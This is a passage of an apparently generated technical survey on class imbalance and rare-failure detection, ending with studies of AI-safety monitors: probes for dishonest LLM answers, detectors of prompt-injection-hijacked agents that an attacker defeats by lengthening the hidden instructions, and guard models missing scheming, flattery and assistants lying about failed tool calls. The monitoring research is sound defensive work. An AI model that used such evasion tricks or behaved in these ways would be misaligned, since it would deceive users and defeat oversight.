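With b = 0.05, a reported probability of 50% means odds of 1, so the true odds are 0.05 and the true probability is 4.8%. A reported 90% becomes 31%, and a reported 99% becomes 83%. With SMOTE, this correction is only approximate, because its artificial failures don't follow the same distribution as the real ones.

Developers can also downsample the common class and then upweight it, as Google advises in its teaching text. A developer who keeps 5% of the normal cases multiplies the loss on each of them by 20. The total loss is then the same on average as on the full data, so the predicted probabilities need no correction. With 495 normal cases and 100 failures left, a batch of 64 almost always contains failures, which reduces the noise in the rare class's gradient. But the weights restore the common class's larger gradient, so gradient domination remains.

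The choice between correcting the odds and upweighting matters if the model is too simple. In Fithian and Hastie's oatmeal example, where the natural and balanced samples led to different rankings, upweighting would reproduce the natural fit, while correcting the odds would keep the balanced fit. If the model has the right form, both methods approach the same answer, but correcting the odds gives more precise estimates because it treats the retained cases as a sample with known proportions.

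### Clinical models with too many patients at high risk

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing more carefully than most, because doctors use the predicted probabilities themselves. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted that rebalancing would make the probabilities too high and that moving the threshold would have much the same effect on recall as rebalancing, then tested both predictions with logistic regression.

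Their first dataset covered women with ovarian tumours, and 518 of the 2,695 women in the training set had a malignant tumour. They trained models on the original data, on undersampled data, on data with malignant cases duplicated, and on SMOTE data. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the model caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones. With any of the resampling methods, or with the original data and the threshold lowered to the training prevalence of 19%, it caught 69–75% and wrongly flagged 22–26%.

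They also simulated 24 situations with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients and repeated each one 2,000 times. To measure overestimation they used the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to every logit to make the predictions right on average. If rebalancing to equal class sizes only shifts the logits, this intercept should be minus the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. The prediction is close:

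| Data | Share with the disease or event | Predicted intercept | Observed after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The strongest evidence that resampling only moves the threshold is that the median AUROC was never lower with the original data than after rebalancing, and that subtracting a constant removed almost all of the average error.

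Adjusting the predictions by a constant couldn't correct every error that resampling caused. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent copying rare cases, also made high risks too high and low risks too low, as happens when a model overfits. Undersampling often lowered the AUROC, most of all when events were rare, the sample was small and there were many features. In the hardest case, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without it to estimate 24 weights.

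Uncorrected probabilities also lead to bad decisions. A doctor who refers women for surgery at a risk of 30% accepts about two unnecessary referrals for each cancer found. The rebalanced models put so many healthy women above this level that, on the usual scoring of benefits and harms, using them was worse than referring nobody. Similarly, anyone who sets a threshold based on how harmful each error is, as Elkan recommended, would flag too many normal cases with a failure detector trained on balanced data unless the probabilities are corrected.

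The simulation was favourable to logistic regression because the true risks followed the same formula as the model. It also left out prevalences below 1% and more flexible methods.

### Models that rank better after rebalancing

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the comparison to several of those methods. In the most imbalanced of their main simulations, 2% of 1,797 patients had the event, or about 36 people. The median AUROC over 2,000 runs was:

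| Training data | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Failures copied | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| SMOTE | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Rebalancing did more than move the threshold here. It raised AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, by up to 0.13 for the support vector machine and up to 0.04 for the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It made XGBoost worse.

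The loss function probably explains much of the improvement in the support vector machine. Its usual loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the score with the sign chosen so that positive means correct. For a group of similar patients whose risk is below 50%, this loss is lowest at a score of −1, whether their risk is 1% or 40%. An ideal support vector machine trained on rare events therefore gives nearly everyone the same score. Rebalancing events from 2% to 50% of the training data makes the ideal score switch from −1 to +1 at a risk of 2% instead of 50%, so it separates many more patients. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because its ideal score rises with risk over the whole range.

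Random forests may have a milder version of the problem. With 36 events, many trees contain no event in the group a patient falls into, so many patients can get a predicted risk at or near zero, with no reliable order among them. The drop in XGBoost's AUROC looks like overfitting, because its logits on new patients were about four times too extreme after training on copies, but only 1.2 times too extreme after training on the original data.

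No rebalanced model had a higher median AUROC than logistic regression on the original data. The patients' measurements followed bell curves, which suits logistic regression, so this ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason to compare a rebalanced model with the best alternative, not only with the same model trained on the original data. On real intensive care records with 166 deaths among 976 training patients, rebalancing helped only the support vector machine, and only slightly. A random forest trained on the original data had the highest AUROC.

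Carriero and colleagues found worse calibration after nearly every correction, and subtracting a constant afterwards didn't always fix it. Their other measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It worsened from 0.02 to between 0.17 and 0.21 after undersampling. The score of 0.02 doesn't by itself show that the original model predicted well, because at 2% prevalence a model that gives everyone a risk of zero also scores 0.02.

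### What benchmarks show about SMOTE

The pattern holds across a wider range of data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested three state-of-the-art classifiers and the weaker ones used in earlier studies. Balancing helped the weak classifiers but not the strong ones. They also identified several other situations in which balancing works, and observed that the earlier studies showing its benefits had focused on such situations.

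Intharah and colleagues ran a benchmark of their own on tabular data and counted how often SMOTE beat training on the original data. The answer depended on the measure:

| Measure | SMOTE better than the original data |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate | 83.5% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 34.3% |

The geometric mean depends on the threshold, while the other two measure ranking, on which SMOTE did either no better than chance or clearly worse. The last measure is the most relevant to rare failures because false alarms among the highest-scoring cases lower it most. With random forests and gradient boosting, choosing a threshold on the training data gave a geometric mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did, without adding artificial cases. SMOTE also lowered both ranking measures for TabPFN, a model pre-trained on artificial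 tables that predicts from the training rows without further training.

According to the survey, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, also found that SMOTE and random resampling did not systematically improve ranking across ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, and that they consistently worsened calibration. Kovács (2019), however, compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets and found a higher average AUROC with SMOTE than without it for all four classifiers tested. Intharah and colleagues attribute most of the independent support for oversampling to weaker classifiers or small margins.

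Some published gains are errors caused by resampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. If a developer copies each failure 99 times before the split, nearly every failure in the test set has an identical copy in the training set. With SMOTE, a test failure may have been interpolated between training failures or used to generate them. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications resample before splitting. They cite more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues split the data first.

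These benchmarks don't report recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their precision–recall results suggest that SMOTE is unlikely to improve this recall on ordinary tabular data, but they don't settle the question for neural networks.

### Image networks trained on repeated failures

For image networks, the evidence is more favourable to oversampling. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) compared oversampling, undersampling, two-phase training and moving the threshold on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Oversampling was the best method in almost all of their tests, and they saw no overfitting from the duplicated examples. Their main measure was AUROC adapted to multiple classes, so it seems that a change of threshold alone can't explain the result.

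With many classes, even constant shifts can change a ranking. Suppose a network gives one photograph a 10% probability of being a cat and 90% of being a dog, and another 9% for cat and 91% for frog. The first ranks higher as a cat. If we make frogs ten times less likely relative to the other classes, the second photograph's cat probability rises to about 50% and the order reverses. A constant shift can't change the ranking in a detector with only two classes, so the result of Buda and colleagues supports oversampling less directly for a failure detector than for a network with ten classes.

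There is also evidence that rebalancing helps the last layer more than the features below it. Intharah and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues (2020), who trained a network on data in its natural proportions, then retrained only the final classifier on balanced samples. This worked better than rebalancing from the start. Like Cao and colleagues' results with deferred weights, this finding counts against the claim that early domination by common classes ruins the features.

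### Discarding data to protect rare groups

Discarding data can change how a detector ranks examples when the imbalance is between groups within a class. Suppose a truck maker has 950 records of faults in winter and 50 in summer, and 950 records of sound trucks in summer and 50 in winter, so the two classes are equal in size. A detector that flags every truck in winter is right 95% of the time but misses every fault in summer. If the maker keeps only 50 records from each of the four groups, the season no longer predicts faults, and the detector has to learn signs of the fault itself. Changing the threshold of a detector that uses only the season can't help it distinguish faulty trucks from sound ones within the same season.

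Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling or reweighting the classes and groups matched the best specialised methods in accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The simpler methods also trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Information about the groups mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer with too few labelled examples of unusual faults to train on might therefore still use those examples to choose a detector.

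*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data can help a linear classifier. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples, and those in a larger group are expected to deviate further. In the proof, the boundary's tilt towards the misleading feature depends on the difference between the largest deviations expected in the large and small groups, which disappears when the groups are the same size.

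How much discarding data helps depends on the tails of the distribution. In a normal distribution, the largest of 100 values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x², the same increase in sample size raises the typical maximum from about 10 to about 100. Discarding data helps most in this heavy-tailed case, where a few extreme values in the large groups would otherwise determine the direction of the boundary.

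These results concern accuracy on the worst group, which can improve while average performance falls. If trucks really break down more often in winter, the season helps predict faults, so a detector that ignores it will catch fewer faults overall at the same false positive rate. Balancing groups is worthwhile when the link between season and faults exists only in the records, or when missing a fault in a rare group is especially serious.

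### How much the normal cases are worth

Undersampling discards most of the data, yet it often costs little. The reason is that precision depends mainly on the smaller class. A classifier has to estimate how the average failure differs from the average normal case. For a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, the typical error in this difference is

√(1/number of failures + 1/number of normal cases)

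| Failures | Normal cases | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99,900 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.141 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.077 |

Discarding 99% of the normal cases raises the error by 5%. With those cases still discarded, finding another 100 failures lowers the error by about a quarter. Copying the 100 failures leaves the error at 0.100, because copies contain no new measurements. A program that treats 99,900 copies as separate cases would report an error of 0.004, about 22 times too small.

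Wang's *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) extends this to logistic regression. It considers datasets in which the number of failures grows, but more slowly than the total number of cases. *A Selective Review on Statistical Methods for Massive Data Computation* (2024) explains that this describes rare events better than the usual assumption of a fixed prevalence. In this setting, the information about the weights grows with the number of failures rather than with the total number of cases.

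The formula also shows what undersampling costs. After correction of the intercept, cases with features x contribute information in proportion to

e^(βx) / (1 + c e^(βx))

The product c e^(βx) is the odds of failure in the reduced training set, where e^(βx) is the factor by which the features raise the odds and c depends on how many normal cases remain. Undersampling loses about 9% of the information from cases where these odds are 0.1, half where they are 1, and 91% where they are 10. When many normal cases remain for each failure, c is close to zero and the loss is negligible for almost all values of x.

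Undersampling does the most damage when it discards normal cases that look like failures. Fithian and Hastie's sampling method is designed to keep those cases. It first fits a rough model, then keeps a normal case with higher probability if the model scores it as a likely failure. Random undersampling keeps every normal case with equal probability. Developers can train on a reduced set, but they still need many normal cases to choose a threshold with a low false positive rate.

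When a logistic regression model has the right form for the data, copying rare examples can't improve on fitting the original data. Ordinary maximum likelihood already gives the most precise estimates that large samples allow, and copying can only move the fit away from them. If copying helps, it must do so in another way, such as by improving the path of training or by compensating for a loss unsuited to rare events or a model too simple for the data.

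An experiment on simulated machine faults supports the emphasis on the number of failures. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares 14 detectors trained on 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 0.05% to 20% were faults. Which detector was best depended strongly on the total number of faults in the training set. Adding more healthy examples had insignificant benefits in most cases.

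### The best training mix need not be 50:50

Most developers who rebalance make the classes equal. In *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025) studied whether that is the best choice, using a model they could solve exactly. All cases come from one bell-shaped distribution, and those beyond a hidden flat boundary near its edge are failures. A linear classifier must learn this boundary from labelled examples. How well the classifier does depends on its offset and on how closely its direction matches that of the true boundary.

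In this model, the direction alone determines how well the classifier ranks cases, so ranking can be studied separately from the threshold. Training at the natural prevalence never gave the best direction. Pezzicoli and colleagues explain this by counting the possible classifiers. When failures are rare, a classifier that calls almost everything normal makes few errors whatever its direction. Far more classifiers fit this description than place the boundary correctly, so training with random noise tends to end at one of them. With a more balanced mix, ignoring either class causes too many errors.

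The best mix was usually not exactly 50:50, and two effects shift it in opposite directions. Failures lie just beyond the boundary, because the cloud of cases thins out quickly. At 1% prevalence, a randomly chosen failure is 99 times as likely as a randomly chosen normal case to lie within a given tiny distance of the boundary. A failure therefore gives more information about where the boundary is, which favours a larger share of failures. But if failures are very rare, the typical normal case lies far from the boundary, and many different boundaries fit in the gap between the two classes, which more normal cases help to fill.

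Which effect is larger depends on the prevalence, the number of examples for each feature and the noise in training. With a natural prevalence of 16% and about as many examples as features, balanced accuracy was highest with slightly more failures than normal cases, but changing the share of failures from 40% to 60% altered it by about 1.5 percentage points at most. The share mattered more when training was noisier, as it is with a high learning rate or small batches. Pezzicoli and colleagues report consistent results from image networks, but they also cite earlier tests on a range of tasks in which a share of failures below 50% was consistently best.

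In another solvable model, from *Restoring balance* (2024), the classes are two separate groups, and equal numbers of each are instead best for training performance when the margin is large and the data unlimited. Pezzicoli and colleagues attribute the difference to how informative each class is. If examples of one class reveal more about the boundary than examples of the other, there is no reason to expect an equal mix to be best.

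Their conclusion about ranking also needs care. The total number of training examples stays the same as the mix changes, so raising the share of failures from 27% to 50% nearly doubles the number of distinct failures. Pezzicoli and colleagues apply the result to weighting and resampling as well, but copying failures adds no distinct ones. Some of the improvement in direction may come from having more distinct failures, as Wang's result would predict. The model is a better guide for a developer who can still decide which cases to collect and label than for one who can only copy or discard existing ones.

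Developers can still tune the training mix, but the best mix can depend on how they measure performance. In the solvable model, accuracy on test data in natural proportions was highest for mixes with few failures, because those mixes produced classifiers that labeled nearly everything normal. Recall alone was highest when the training data contained only failures. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate, on held-out cases that have not been resampled, avoids favoring either extreme.

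## What detectors of severe failures show

Developers of a detector for severe failures often have a handful of failures and thousands of normal cases. They can train on all the normal cases or keep only as many as there are failures. If detectors miss failures because the common class dominates the gradient, the extra normal cases should make the detector worse at catching failures. If detectors miss failures because they were trained on too few of them, the extra normal cases should do no harm and may help by showing more precisely what normal cases look like.

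### A few failures among 1,750 normal cases

Tyagi and Heimersheim made this comparison with probes for two tasks. One set of probes detected spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. The other detected dishonest answers from the activations of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An answer was dishonest if the model gave in to pressure and contradicted a fact it had stated correctly under neutral questioning. The balanced training sets had equal numbers of both classes. The imbalanced sets always had 1,750 normal emails or 340 honest answers, regardless of how many spam emails or dishonest answers they had. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the email probes on spam text messages, which were not in the training set.

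The table shows how much the imbalanced sets changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC:

| Test | Rare examples in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
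| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

On data like the training data, the extra normal cases helped most when failures were scarcest. Sampling error can explain this. With five spam emails and 1,750 normal ones, a probe can estimate the difference between the class averages about as precisely as with ten emails of each kind, so keeping all the normal emails helps as much as doubling a set of five of each. With 100 spam emails, the estimate is already fairly precise, so the extra normal emails help less.

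Most of these probes used class weights, so the result doesn't show that developers can ignore imbalance. Linear probes, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rewrites activations as a small number of active features), gave both classes equal total weight. With five spam emails, each one counted 350 times as much as a normal email. Both kinds of probe also used regularisation, which preserves the effect of class weights. They are logistic regressions with a single lowest loss, so early domination doesn't affect the final probe if training runs to completion. The experiment therefore supports keeping the normal data and weighting the classes.

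Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each word of a text, behaved differently. Their AUROC was lower with the imbalanced email data, and they often had high recall after balanced training. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that large numbers of normal examples overwhelm these probes. The settings they list for attention probes include no class weight, so gradient domination is a plausible cause.

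Early stopping is another possible explanation. The attention probes stopped training after ten passes without an improvement of at least 0.005. If the rule used the average loss, a probe with one spam email among 1,751 could stop too soon, because learning to recognise that email would lower the loss by at most 0.0048. Retraining the attention probes with class weights, and separately without early stopping, would show which explanation is right.

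The losses on text messages are a warning for anyone who expects failures to change. With more normal emails, a probe learns more precisely how these spam emails differ from these normal ones, and part of that difference may not carry over to other kinds of message. Spam is also easy for a modern language model to recognize, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly. Subtle misconduct by an AI system may be much harder to detect from its activations.

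### Generated failures and repeated failures

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new spam emails based on one to ten real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam emails this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 10.4 points, which was about as good as having twice as many real ones. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling the number of spam emails worked best.

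Performance fell when the number of generated emails reached 10 or 20 times the original number, and it fell most when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style instead of what makes an email spam. Probes that compare a case with the average of each class did much worse, probably because many similar emails pull the average towards themselves. Sparse-feature probes, however, kept improving even at 20 times the original number.

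A language model that has read a lot of spam can write new examples that add some information from its own training, which copying an existing email can't do. It can add much less about a failure that nobody has seen before. Tyagi and Heimersheim raise a harder problem with misaligned AI. If only the misaligned system can produce examples of its misconduct, developers can't easily check whether they are realistic or varied.

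Repeating real failures in the training data can also go wrong when the failures are of several kinds. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) fine-tuned an open language model to grade how safely chatbots respond to people in distress. This judge scores six qualities of each response from 0 to 5 and flags signs of a crisis. About 17% of the responses were failures, so they included three copies of each failure in the training data.

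But 92% of the failures involved unsafe advice or poor boundaries, such as encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. Tripling every failure raised the share of boundary failures in training from 17% to 36% and the share of advice failures from 6% to 13%. The judge began to give low scores for advice and boundaries too freely. Keeman and Keeman then left these two kinds at their natural frequency and repeated only the rarer kinds, a method they call stratified oversampling. Agreement in the table is an intraclass correlation, for which 1 means identical scores:

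| Measure | Before fine-tuning | All failures tripled | Only rarer kinds repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on the overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Recall of failures | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Tripling all the failures hardly changed agreement on the overall score, and recall rose, but the separate scores for advice and boundaries got worse. Recalibrating these scores afterwards recovered about 16% of the lost agreement on the overall score and no recall. Recalibration would have repaired a simple shift in the scores, so resampling must also have changed how they ranked the responses.

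The evidence for this is thin. The judge had to match a weighted blend of grades from three commercial models. Keeman and Keeman chose the weights using ratings from a single psychologist, who had also helped design the scoring system. He rated 201 responses, and the comparison of how well chatbots handled a crisis used only about 11 of them. Most of the 3,000 responses used to evaluate the final judge also seem to have been in its training data. Still, developers can easily check how oversampling changes the share of each kind of failure before they train.

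### Removing the easy normal cases

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, reduced the imbalance by discarding normal cases that are easy to recognise. They predicted crashes of a simulated moon lander and falls of a simulated two-legged walker. The data had about 12,600 normal moments for each crash and about 15,600 for each fall. They blame gradient domination for the poor results of ordinary classifiers on such data.

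Easy cases can still affect a network's training after it has learned to recognise them. If the network gives each of 12,600 normal moments a crash probability of 0.001, together they push the offset down by 12.6, while one missed crash pushes it up by less than 1.

Bai and colleagues first trained a model on pairs of one failure and one normal moment, teaching it to score the failure higher. For the lander, they could then discard 95% of the normal moments while keeping 99.3% of the crashes, which lowered the ratio of normal moments to crashes to about 630:1. They then trained a larger classifier on the remaining data, using class-balanced batches in one half of the network and ordinary batches in the other. Finally, they adjusted its last layers using only runs that ended in a crash or fall.

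The finished detector caught 99.2% of the lander's crashes with a false positive rate of 0.94%, and 93.1% of the walker's falls with a false positive rate of 8.3%. Bai and colleagues report that it outperformed class-balanced sampling and two other standard methods. These results are consistent with gradient domination but don't isolate its effect, because the same steps that reduced the imbalance also changed the network and the loss.

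The false alarms show how demanding such tasks are. At the training ratios, the lander's detector would raise about 120 false alarms for each crash it caught, and the walker's about 1,400 for each fall. With the costs from the truck example, 10 for an unnecessary check and 500 for a missed fault, 120 false alarms cost 1,200, more than twice as much as the crash they help to catch. The lander's detector pays for itself only if a miss costs at least 120 times as much as a false alarm. (Some of the false alarms may be useful. Bai and colleagues count only the moment of the crash as a failure, so an alarm just before it counts as false.)

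### Poor precision after nearly balanced training

A detector can raise mostly false alarms even when neither gradient domination nor a shortage of failures is the cause. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The detectors examine the agent's record of tool use and flag sessions in which the agent seems to have followed the hidden instructions. In the 11 published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

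They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions. About 44% of these were successful attacks, and the main detectors also used class weights. They chose each threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, needed no training. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, and it used its own rule for raising an alarm. The table shows the results on new AgentDrift sessions and the precision if 2% of sessions were attacks:

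| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The logistic regression would raise about 12 false alarms for each real attack. The threshold can't be the main problem, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, is only 23% for the logistic regression and 38% for the recurrent network at 2% prevalence. The logistic regression's inputs are little more than which tools the agent used and how long their outputs were, and many harmless sessions resemble attacks in these respects.

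Its precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table applies to a mix with 27% hard negatives. A developer who tests a detector only on ordinary cases can overestimate its precision threefold, even with the right prevalence.

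Abbasi and colleagues also trained a classifier on the full text of the sessions. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on the test sessions, but it did so by recognising templates. The program that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each category of session. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacks.

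When Abbasi and colleagues tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs by real AI agents, every detector did about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs trained on AgentDojo instead reached 0.74 to 0.996 on new tasks. The designs could learn the task, and AgentDrift had thousands of attacks to learn from, but what the detectors learned from it didn't apply to AgentDojo.

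AlignmentCheck did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its alarms were still unreliable. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 9.6% with Llama 3.3 as the language model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 32% on AgentDojo but only 5.4% on AgentDrift, so a decision rule that works fairly well on one set of sessions can fail on another.

An attacker can also exploit what a detector has learned. The logistic regression relied heavily on the length of the tools' outputs, which were shorter in attacked AgentDrift sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the hidden instructions, the regression's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the recurrent network's fell from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked an agent.

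### Failures of kinds that were not in the training data

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how well monitors recognise new kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, which deliberately excludes seven kinds of failure. They fine-tuned a language model (Gemma 2 9B) on this set to create a guard model, a classifier that predicts whether a conversation is unsafe. In test data from the same source as the training set, 27% of the conversations were unsafe, so the class imbalance was mild.

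They also combined the guard model's score with two measures of how unusual a conversation is. One is perplexity, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations finds the text hard to predict. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe conversations, allowing for how much these vary in each direction. Both are one-class methods. The table shows recall at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations:

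| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard model with both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing tools or errors | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

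Feng and colleagues report average recall of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with the added measures. These averages match the table only if they include the familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%.

The guard model was trained on plenty of unsafe examples, and its recall on familiar failures was high. It missed other failures because they differed from its training examples. For instance, every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeded and was labeled "safe". The guard model seems to have learned that conversations with tool calls are safe, so it missed nearly every conversation in which a call failed and the assistant lied about it.

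The one-class measures helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with tools and code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a lie in one sentence barely changes it. The measures also cause false positives that the 1% false positive rate doesn't include. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was not in the training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both measures it flagged 97.8%.

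This false alarm is easy to fix once someone notices it. When only the Mahalanobis distance was added to the guard model, including 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data that define "normal" cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing average recall on failures. Developers can keep correcting a one-class detector this way because they can easily collect harmless examples, whereas they can't collect examples of failures that have not yet happened.

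Training on more varied failures might teach a guard model to recognise new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained seven guard models, each with one of the missing kinds added. For each kind, they counted the failures that at least one of the six models trained on another kind could catch. They compared this count with that of a single model trained on all six other kinds. If variety itself helps, the single model should catch more. It caught clearly more for scheming and hidden tool use, but the difference was small for most kinds. The comparison somewhat favours the separate models, because each can raise false alarms on a different 1% of safe conversations.

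A larger guard model also did better, but increasing size was less efficient than using the one-class measures. The best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a standalone guard model about 20 times larger.

### Looking for more failures

If failures are too few or too similar, the most direct remedy is to find more of them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a person who labels 10,000 random cases finds about ten failures. If a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate selects the cases instead, about 8% of them are failures, so a person who labels 10,000 finds about 830. In active learning, developers repeatedly label the cases that the current detector scores as most suspicious or most uncertain, retrain it, and use the new version to choose the next cases.

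The method finds more failures of the kinds that the detector already partly recognises. It is less useful for failures that the detector classifies as normal with high confidence. For those, developers can use adversarial search, in which people or programs try to produce failures that the detector misses.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject a language model's continuations of short stories if a character gets hurt in them. Although they chose story openings that were likely to lead to injuries, only 10% of the initial training examples contained one. They therefore repeated the examples with injuries up to five times. This seemed to help in a small experiment, but the effect was not statistically significant.

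Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and a language model paraphrased them. In a later round, the contractors had a tool that showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier. They removed one ordinary example for each new example they added, so a larger training set can't explain any improvement.

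The extra examples made no difference on ordinary test stories. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and the later ones missed 2 or 3. The miss rate was low because the threshold was very strict, rejecting any continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Injuries made up 2.4% of the test set, so only about 9% of the rejections were correct. This was acceptable because the story model could write another continuation, and people who compared the stories saw no loss of quality. The same threshold would create far too much work if a person had to review every rejection.

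The search made the classifier harder to fool, and this benefit appeared when people attacked it. With the rewriting tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find an injury that the original classifier missed and 26 minutes to find one that the final classifier missed. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes for the original classifier to 44 for the final one. The injuries that later classifiers missed were also less blatant.

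Some developers now generate much of their training data. Feng and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers, a 2025 jailbreak defence trained on synthetic data, as one of the most promising approaches. The spam experiments suggest that the variety of such data matters at least as much as the quantity.

### What a test without misses proves

Developers with few examples of failures also have trouble measuring how well a detector works. If the true miss rate is r, a detector catches all of n independent test failures with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For 30 failures and a miss rate of 9.5%, this probability is 5%. A detector that catches all 30 may therefore still miss almost one failure in ten. When a detector misses none of n test failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n.

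A similar calculation applies when developers use known failures to choose the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to do this with a guarantee on the average miss rate. If a threshold misses a share R of n known failures, it satisfies a target ε when

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

A threshold that catches all n known failures still can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 30 known failures. The next failure is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31, so it has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring lowest and escaping detection.

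This is an average over all the sets of 30 failures that the developer might have collected. With an unlucky set the miss rate can be much higher, and the 95% limit covers most of these cases:

| Known failures, none missed | Average guarantee | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
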